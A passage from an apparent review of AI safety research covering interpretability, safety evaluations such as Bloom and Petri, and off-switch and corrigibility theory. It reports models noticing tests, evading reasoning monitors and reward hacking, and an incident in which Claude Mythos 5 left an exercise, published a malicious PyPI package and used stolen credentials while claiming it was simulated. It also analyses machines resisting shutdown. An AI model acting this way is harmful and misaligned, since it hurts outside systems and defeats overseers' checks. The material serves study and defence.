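In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a researcher whom others address as Richard objected to this shift, arguing that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody can say in advance what they will be good for. Richard's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have justified their work by its effects within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. In an appendix, the post's authors agree that some researchers should do curiosity-driven work, though they disagree among themselves about how much the field needs. They also think it already attracts too many people, because researchers enjoy it.

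*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more specifically that if researchers judge interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods on measured tasks, the work that survives may not be the work that produced understanding. This seems to describe the incentive correctly. A probe that raises detection by two points will pass such a test, while a correct account of how a model represents its own goals may not raise any score for years.

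Full understanding of a network would be most valuable where researchers have no proxy task, for example when looking for a deceptive strategy that only a more capable model would think of. Someone who knew how the network arrives at its answers might find such a strategy before the model used it. Lindsey's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, alongside its more immediate work.

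Such knowledge would have to be reliable, and researchers still can't be sure what head 2.6 of Pythia-160M does. A complete account of a large model would contain far more claims about components like this one than people could check by hand. It would therefore require tests that agents can run on each claim without an expert, and good evidence that those tests catch wrong explanations. Early steps include swapping heads, planting heads that do nothing and practising on circuits with known answers. The same tests would be useful to someone who only wants to explain a single head.

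## Safety evaluations: writing tests and showing what they measure

A safety evaluation puts a model in a situation where it could misbehave and records how often it does, without examining the network's internals. The steps are to imagine a failure, write scenarios that might provoke it, run the model through them, grade the transcripts and interpret the score. AI tools now do most of the work in the middle three steps.

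### From an imagined failure to a score

A model shows delusional sycophancy when it goes along with a user's psychotic or fantastical beliefs, for example by encouraging a user who claims to talk to a pet by telepathy. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turned this idea into a benchmark. The researcher writes a "seed", which describes the behaviour and may include a few example conversations. An agent works out how the behaviour might appear, then invents scenarios, each with a simulated user and a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The agent then plays the user for up to five turns and makes up the output of any tool the model calls. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and the elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

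Petri, the auditing tool from the training experiments, explores more broadly than Bloom. Its auditor, the model that runs the scenarios, can rewind a conversation with the target model and try a different approach. Its judge scores many kinds of behaviour at once. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every target, and three judges each scored all 362 transcripts, for a total of 1,086 scores per target.

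Gupta and colleagues took only a few days to conceive, refine and generate benchmarks for four behaviours. They tested each of 16 models with three sets of 100 conversations per behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in all. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person 1,600 hours, about 40 working weeks. The researchers put most of their own effort into a small trial batch, which they read to check whether the scenarios captured what they intended.

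The scores are easier to compare than to interpret. A Petri score depends on how many of the seed instructions could plausibly provoke the behaviour, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary, so a deception score of 0.1 doesn't mean that a model deceives people a tenth of the time. Even comparisons can depend on which model acts as the auditor. When Gupta's team tested a model instructed to become ever more peppy, most auditors found a gap of about 6 points between it and the normal version, but GPT-5 found a gap of 1 point.

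### How far to trust the judge

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's judges by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75. A correlation of 1 means that two judges put the transcripts in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Opus's scores matched the human scores most closely at the top and bottom of the scale, which is reassuring for a measure that depends only on whether a transcript scored at least 7.

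These figures probably slightly overstate how well the judges perform, because the team had refined the judge's instructions using mistakes that these two models made. There were also only about three transcripts for each of the 12 behaviours, so a judge could be poor at recognising one behaviour without lowering the correlation much. Claude judges gave the same transcript almost the same score every time, but that doesn't show the scores were right, because a judge can repeat a mistake.

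False alarms matter less than misses. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 conversations and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 conversations there will be about 10 real failures and 100 false alarms, and a person can read that many transcripts in a day or two. But if the judge misses the 10 failures, nobody will look at them. A group with only a few hours for checking should therefore spend some of that time reading transcripts the judge passed.

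Bloom is also poorly suited to testing behaviour that depends on objective correctness, such as whether a model completed a task it said it had completed. Gupta and colleagues warn that the judge may not be capable enough to tell.

### Scenarios that a model can see through

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Petri 2.0* separates two sources of this evaluation awareness. Some clues come from details around the task, such as a user who doesn't talk like a real person or a tool whose outputs contradict each other, and better writing can remove them. Other clues are part of the task itself. For example, a scenario about misusing secret files has to give the model access to secret files, which is itself suspicious.

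Anthropic tried to remove the avoidable clues in two ways. People rewrote the seeds with more background, and a classifier sent implausible auditor messages back for rewriting before the target saw them. Together these changes cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. But the more natural scenarios also made opportunities for misbehaviour harder to notice, and some models missed them. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which Anthropic thinks is probably because they didn't notice the opportunities.

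Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, supplied the auditor with system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments. Their measure of how easily Petri transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Realism may matter little for this behaviour, or the models may still have been able to tell that they were being tested, since 32.8% is still low.

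This is easiest to measure when a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic expects its changes to reduce unwritten awareness too, but has no concrete evidence of how much. Ivanov, who builds evaluations meant to look like production data, suggests in a forum comment that Petri's measures work better on awareness that models write down than on awareness found by another detection method.

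Awareness of being tested is common in current models. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, reports even more signs of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, notes that the newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes written reasoning a weaker guide to whether the model has noticed a test. Steering, which Lindsey's team used on Sonnet 4.5, does not depend on what the model writes, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

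### Real systems taken for a simulation

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model tries to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic assessed four incidents in September 2026 in which Claude models left such exercises and broke into real organisations' systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

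Claude Mythos 5 did the worst damage. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and reported that Claude had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. Anthropic then tested that explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with the evidence edited. Clearer signs of a real system made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same tool outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise them as real. Anthropic now thinks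 the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing, and regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own account.

Reruns also changed the interpretation of a more reassuring incident, in which an internal research model stopped its attack after discovering that the target was real. In most of Anthropic's reruns, the model kept attacking, so the original retreat may have been luck. Anyone who read only the original transcript would have misjudged how the model usually behaves.

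These models behaved badly in the real world while saying they were in a test, whereas the usual worry is that a model which suspects a test will behave too well. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness just by assuming that real behaviour will be somewhat worse than behaviour in the test.

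Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. They may have been able to tell because a language model wrote the messages that supposedly came from people. The 30% could therefore reflect recklessness, an unconvincing simulation, or both, and Anthropic can't yet tell how much each contributed.

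AI judges also had trouble catching the incidents. One of Anthropic's monitors, a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because talk of a simulation in the reasoning led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning does not always help. In the research model's case, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and their results, and it caught the incident with the reasoning included because the model had stated the harm there. Running a judge both with and without the reasoning, and reading the transcripts where the two verdicts differ, would have caught both incidents.

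### What a clean test permits

Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)^3000

The probability of seeing no failures is 5% when the failure rate *p* is 0.000998. At any higher rate, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure, so it bounds the rate at about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. For *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

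| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures this permits in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 million |
| 362 | 0.8% | 8 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The number of trials in the second row is the number of transcripts per model in Petri 2.0. These transcripts come in pairs built on the same seed, so they are not fully independent and the true limit is looser.

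The limit on the failure rate can rise a great deal if the trials aren't independent. If the 3,000 trials are 100 scenarios run 30 times each, and the model handles a given scenario the same way every time, there are effectively only 100 trials and the limit rises to 3%. A judge that misses half the failures doubles the limit. Trials that the model recognises as tests may not count at all. If it recognises 41% of the 3,000 and behaves well in those regardless of how it would act outside a test, about 1,770 are left and the limit is 1.7 in 1,000. The problem is worse if the model recognises exactly the scenarios where it could seriously misbehave, because the remaining trials then contain no evidence about serious misbehaviour.

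The table also treats every use as alike, which the incidents show is misleading. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. It used a first scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases of similar severity. Seven runs in 481 million is a tiny rate, but Mythos 5 misbehaved about four times in five in the simulated version of its exercise. Three runs of that scenario would have had a 99% chance of exposing the problem at least once.

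A failure can be rare because a model occasionally gives a bad answer to an ordinary request, or because it reliably goes wrong in a situation that rarely comes up. More sampling finds the occasional bad answer, and cleverer sampling finds it sooner. Neither helps much in finding the second kind of failure until someone thinks of the situation that causes it.

### Estimating bad answers that rarely appear

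Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a model gives when sampled repeatedly. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. With sampling switched off, so that each request got one fixed answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

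Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling. They made an unsafe copy of the model by steering its internal activity away from refusal, sampled answers from the copy, and corrected for the fact that the copy gives harmful answers too often. A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write, so the correction is exact. If the original model gives answer *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the unsafe copy with probability *q*(*x*), then

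estimated risk = average of [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

over the sampled answers, where *h*(*x*) is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the copy half the time. For simplicity, assume every harmful answer has the same ratio, 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original's true rate. Five hundred answers from the original would most likely include no harmful ones.

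In the experiments, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That made it practical to test small changes in wording, some of which had very large effects. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million. Rewording the question without changing its meaning raised the estimate to 19%, a roughly 200,000-fold increase that a developer who tested only the original wording would have missed.

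Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case. If a share *F* of test requests have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. With *F* at 99.9% and 1,000 new requests, that is 63%. The forecasts were accurate on held-back requests. But the data consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random, so nearly every held-back request was a rewording of one in the test set, whereas real users will ask about things that no test request resembles.

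The method assumes that new requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, that the judge is reliable, and that the unsafe copy misbehaves in the same ways as the original. If the original gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy almost never gives, a few hundred samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Building the copy by steering requires access to the model's weights, although *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies the problem for models that outsiders can only query. The experiments covered single answers from models that do not reason at length, whereas the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

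### Testing the test with planted faults

Researchers can check an evaluation for a known failure by running it on a model known to have that failure, much as they check interpretability methods on networks whose workings are known. Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering the user or defending inanimate objects. Their evaluation tool, Bloom, distinguished nine of the ten from the normal versions. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the normal model promoted itself just as much. Bloom's measurement was therefore correct, and the researchers had been wrong to assume that the normal model lacked the fault.

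A fault that a model acquires in training may be harder to spot than one that follows from an instruction. Anthropic has also tested a fault of this kind, in a simplified re-creation of an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. The only way to succeed in the exercise is to attack a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to reward hack, and it attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did so in any run.

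The 38% result shows that the exercise is not too difficult and that a model can find the route, so the zeros are decent evidence that production models are less inclined to attack in this setting. The error bar on the 38% is consistent with about 50 runs. If each production model had a similar number of runs, its true attack rate could still be nearly 6%.

After the same incident, OpenAI built its own test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification of how its tests relate to the model's training and to the incident, and cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A developer that knows about a failure can train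 against it as well as test for it, so a good score on the new test may do little to predict the next failure.

Even a relevant test may show a difference too small to act on. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early training environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without these environments scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers that a mistake. On a test written after the incidents, which scores biased reasoning from 1 to 10, Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, while a version trained with a wider range of impossible-task environments averaged 2.8.

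### Running out of tasks that are hard enough

Some safety arguments depend on a model being unable to do something, such as carry out AI research by itself. To support them, evaluators need tasks that the model fails. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without writing more hard tasks. METR did see the model misread nuanced instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

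METR ran only a few tests of its own when it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September. It relied mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Such an assessment can be sound, but the evidence used to check the developer's claims comes largely from the developer itself.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder for METR to measure. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human if a model has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly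 seven working weeks. Timing even one person on one task of that length would take METR about half the time the horizon takes to double.

METR's new tests also cover judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

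### Failures that nobody has imagined

Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It found no warning of them in its pre-release audits. The missing step was thinking of the scenario, since it would have been easy to run and a non-expert could have recognised the attack on PyPI in the transcript.

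Writing safety evaluations depends more on new human ideas than work on training methods does, where agents with a fixed score and published papers needed few. Petri's seed writers report that they spend most of their time listing possible behaviours and situations, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. Anthropic's own list now includes runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents working together, and the company expects that other gaps remain.

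METR's result is a reason to be wary of handing this step to AI, but finding one scenario in which a model misbehaves is easier than inventing a whole evaluation. Such a scenario is also much easier to check than a finding that the model behaves well. A person can read the transcript, rerun the scenario a few times and ask whether anything like it could happen in real use. A group could therefore let agents try thousands of strange situations, accept that most will be useless, and have people read the transcripts with the worst behavior, which is roughly how Anthropic intended Petri to work.

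If the agents find nothing, the group learns much less, because nobody knows how many situations the agents should have tried, and they may share the target's blind spots. The current version of Petri, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lets users choose a different model for each role, so auditor models from several developers can test the same target. This should widen the search somewhat, though these models were all trained on much the same human writing about how AI might fail.

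## Alignment theory: checking a proof and checking its definitions

A theorem holds in every situation that meets its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test. This makes theory attractive to people who worry about failures that no evaluation would find. The hard part is then judging whether a real AI system meets the assumptions.

### From a concept to a claim about a real system

Theory work has five steps. A researcher chooses a concept (such as an AI's willingness to be switched off), states it formally, conjectures something about it, tries to prove the conjecture, and argues that the theorem applies to systems people build or might build. AI can help with all five steps, but a machine can check only some of them.

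| Step | What a machine can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a concept | Almost nothing | Whether it captures the thing people worry about |
| Stating it formally | Whether the statement is well formed and some example satisfies it | Whether it still means what the words meant |
| Conjecturing | Whether it fails in small cases or is already in print | Whether it would be worth knowing |
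| Proving | Every step, if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean | Whether a proof in ordinary language has gaps |
| Applying the theorem | Precise facts about a particular system | Whether the system resembles the model closely enough |

Even conjecturing needs a good deal of judgement. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) includes instructions for an AI reviewer that can search the literature and run calculations. The reviewer must stop any conjecture that faces a blocking objection. A calculation can refute a conjecture, but the reviewer must use judgement to score how interesting it is from 1 to 3, where 1 means that few people would care.

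### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a machine that is unsure what people want would behave differently.

Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, where *U* can be negative. The human knows *U*. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but has only a probability distribution over *U*. It moves first, and can act at once (which includes disabling its off switch), propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either presses the switch or lets it go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

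| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human, in this game, presses the switch exactly when *U* is negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells a numerical example by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob should ask.

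The general proof is only slightly longer. If Rob asks and Alice is rational, she gets *U* when it is positive and 0 when it is negative, so she always gets the larger of the two. This is at least as good as either alternative in every case, and therefore on average. If Rob thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, asking is strictly better than both alternatives.

A reader can check this in a minute or two. Lean could also check it once someone had defined a belief, a payoff and a rational human formally. But Lean would accept any consistent definition of "rational", even one that doesn't describe any real person.

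### Nine years of argument about the assumptions

Later papers on the game keep this proof but change its assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started this themselves with the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

They therefore added a human who sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the advantage of asking over the best alternative is

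*σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *s* is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with *U*, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should ask if it is unsure and the human is perceptive, but not if it is confident and the human is erratic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) then dropped the normal distribution and the particular pattern of mistakes, calling such assumptions typically unrealistic, and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality.

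Neth's main objection needs only a very small amount of error. Suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value of the hotel between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now let Alice's answer be misleading with probability *ε*, because Rob mishears her or because she deceives herself about what she wants. The value of asking becomes

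0.9 × (1 − *ε*) × 45 + 0.1 × *ε* × (−5) = 40.5 − 41*ε*

Once *ε* exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. In the earlier example, where Rob was less confident, the same calculation gives 18 − 26*ε* for asking and 10 for not asking, so asking is better until Alice's error rate reaches about 31%. The error rate at which the result fails therefore depends heavily on what Rob believed at the start.

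Neth accepts that Rob is right not to ask if his initial beliefs are reasonable. When Alice's answers are unreliable and Rob has good grounds for confidence, she is better off if he ignores a mistaken refusal, just as the toddler is. But the game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard.

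Neth has two answers to the suggestion that refusals to defer would be rare: a single one could do irreversible harm, and people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time. The objection seems decisive against a guarantee, but it does not rule out the broader idea of teaching machines what people want as they go along, which Neth does not reject.

Mistakes by the designers are a separate problem. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered a machine with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. The faulty machine calculates that it gains by continuing whatever the human wants, so it has no reason to obey a shutdown order. In Carey's game this loses 50 points in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, while the human can never gain more than 2, so no instructions from the human can make the game worth playing. A hard-coded rule to obey shutdown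 orders raises the game's value to 0.9, as long as the faulty machine can't avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works. Carey recommends looking for guarantees that require only one small verified module to be correct, instead of all of the machine's beliefs and its reward function, which would also leave people much less to check.

The machine may also know things that the human does not. If Rob has learned that the hotel Alice disliked has been renovated but can't tell her, she may refuse for a reason that no longer applies. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) added this difference in knowledge to the game in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* and found that the machine may then avoid shutdown even when the human is rational.

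Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a further objection, that a machine unsure of its goal might do better still by observing people until it has learned what it can, after which it has no reason to defer. Rob's incentive to ask shrinks in a similar way. Asking is worth 8 points more than booking when Rob is unsure, half a point more when Rob is fairly confident, and nothing extra once Rob is certain that Alice wants the hotel. Defenders of the approach answer that a machine that had learned people's preferences correctly would not need correction. That answer works only if the machine's model of people was right to begin with, so Neth's point about initial beliefs applies here too.

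*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead redesigns what the machine values, so that it accepts shutdown in a version of the game with private information. Someone would still have to show that a trained model has those values. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, and no developer can look up a language model's probability distribution over *U*. This gap between the theory and trained models seems wider than any of the others, and more theorems about the game won't close it.

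### Conceptual research and Carlsmith's reasons for hope

The claim that future AI systems will resemble Rob is an example of what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, meaning work that neither experiments nor formal methods can evaluate well. He defines it by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking it requires. Einstein's relativity doesn't count, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because others could test its predictions and check its mathematics. The off-switch theorem doesn't count either, although much of the argument around it does.

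A commenter on Carlsmith's essay tested its distinction between conceptual research and ordinary science with an example from neuroscience. Two repeatable measurements of how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical messenger gave about 1 and 10 milliseconds. The commenter thought that one of them measured something else, which repeating the measurements would not reveal. Carlsmith agreed that noticing this takes conceptual thinking, but replied that further experiments could test the idea once somebody had it. The example is therefore ordinary science by his definition, and "conceptual" covers less of alignment research than it might seem to.

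Carlsmith gives several reasons for hope about the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Such AIs could then run very large numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. Researchers might train a model on the easiest physics problems, test whether it also does well on harder ones, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on problems too hard for anyone to grade. Interpretability might show whether a model was honestly trying to produce good work. As models have improved, experiments have also begun to address some questions that were once purely conceptual, such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction.

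Another commenter described a serious weakness in the plan to learn from easier problems. If people grade the easier work, an AI that has learned to produce good research will do well, but so will one that has learned to produce research that looks good to people. The quality of their work differs only on the hard problems, where nobody can tell good research from research that looks good. The truth probes that tracked the prescribed answer failed for the same reason.

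If an AI says that an argument is missing an important piece and names it, a competent reader can usually tell whether that is right. A safety argument depends mostly on reports that nothing is missing, which give the reader little to check.

### Recognising a secure cipher

Many plans for automating theory rely on the premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is clearly true of a sudoku, which takes far longer to solve than to check. In a forum discussion about evaluating alignment proposals, one participant argued that ciphers are a better comparison.

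The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a widely used cipher. Before anyone could judge a design like it, cryptographers had to discover the attacks that a good cipher must withstand. One is differential cryptanalysis, which looks for patterns in how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. The participant guessed that designing AES with this knowledge took perhaps a tenth as much effort as acquiring the knowledge. Cryptographers still have no proof that AES is secure. The participant suggested that if they knew exactly how to recognise a secure cipher, finding one would be trivial by comparison.

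The other participant replied that recognising a good cipher is still easier than generating one, and that the same is true of attacks and of gaps in formal definitions of security. Both participants can be right because they are counting different things. Suppose a field spends nine years learning what can go wrong and one year on a design. Checking the next design against the known attacks might take a month, compared with the year it took to produce. But the first trustworthy check depended on those nine years of learning, and it covers only known attacks.

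Alignment theory is still in the early part of those nine years. The list of ways a shutdown proposal can fail grew throughout the arguments above, and nobody has shown that it is complete. Agents could extend it quickly, since an attack on a definition is usually easy to confirm once it is found. A proposal that survived their attacks would deserve more trust, but nobody could say how much longer the agents should keep looking.

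### Proofs that persuade and proofs that a machine accepts

Proving is becoming the easy step by comparison. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026) report that AI tools can now develop rigorous proofs when prompted with only a high-level sketch.

Such tools used to be much less reliable. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five simple problems in combinatorial optimisation, with one or two source papers for each, but did not show it their own conjectures. It came close to a correct proof on the three easier problems. On one of these it derived a different result, which they checked and found to refute their conjecture. It failed on a problem that required combining two papers. On the last problem it proposed the same algorithm they had in mind, but its analysis was wrong. A reviewer in a hurry might well pass an argument like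 that because its answer is the one they expected.

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran a test called First Proof. They chose ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their own unreleased papers and gave everyone a week to prove them, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. According to Anthropic's roundup of science news that month, OpenAI claimed six, but only five of its proofs appeared to be correct, so OpenAI had apparently accepted a faulty proof. Members of the First Proof team found checking the answers surprisingly hard, partly because AI models made mistakes that no human who understood the vocabulary would make.

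Formal checking removes most of this work. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested agents on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, all already translated into a formal language. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, a simple agent resolved 147, at a cost of at most about $167 per result. With $200 per conjecture, the best current models would probably resolve about 216.

Most attempts at difficult problems still fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and counted only verified submissions. GPT-6 Astra proved one and found a counterexample to another, while the other four models resolved none. Its other 66 attempts used up their budget without producing a verified submission. Those failures used a fair amount of computing but no mathematician's time. If the model had instead produced 66 plausible proofs in ordinary language,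 someone would have had to read each one carefully.

A formal checker can't detect that a correctly proved theorem has the wrong meaning. Software also translated the sequence conjectures into formal statements, but anyone can independently test a sequence's formal definition by computing the first few terms and comparing them with the published ones. Nobody has published a comparable list of correct values for a concept such as corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction and shutdown.

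### What the impossibility results rule out

Some theorists argue that nobody can verify alignment even in principle. The argument usually starts from Rice's theorem of 1953. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

No algorithm can judge the safety of every program. Suppose a harmless assistant is modified to run some other program, *P*, in the background and delete the user's files if *P* ever finishes. The modified assistant is safe exactly when *P* runs forever. An algorithm that could judge the safety of every program could therefore decide, for every *P*, whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

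Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies this to alignment and extends it in two directions. First, Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all finite configurations, so the limit remains even for finite machines such as real hardware. Second, no algorithm can always tell whether a self-rewriting system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

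Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the question is decidable for a fixed finite system, though the computation may take too long to be practical. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, different ten-token prompts. Testing them all at a billion prompts a second would take 10⁴¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A cleverer method need not test every input, but Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects results showing that verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all cases of such problems quickly.

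These results concern the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges, and do not show that every restricted system or every property is hard to verify. The theorems rule out a procedure that gives a correct and definite answer for every system, but not procedures that sometimes answer "don't know", proofs about one particular system, or systems that engineers design so that a proof is possible. Similarly, no algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers, but mathematicians still prove new ones, and in November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude.

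*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) pursues the last of these options. Engineers would start from components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could also add a judge that examines each output and replaces a bad one with a harmless dummy. The system would then provably satisfy the judge, though it would be somewhat slower and less accurate. According to the paper, the main practical difficulty is defining the judge, and no theorem can show that the definition is right.

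Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no system can be both truly general and persistently certifiable as safe. This goes further than the theorems, which rule out a method that works for all general systems. The safety of some of those systems could still be provable. For example, a developer could build a system that accepts a change to its own code only with a proof that the change is safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. Whether the restricted system would still be general enough to be useful depends on what "general" means, which Rice's theorem does not settle.

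### Where theory programmes report delays

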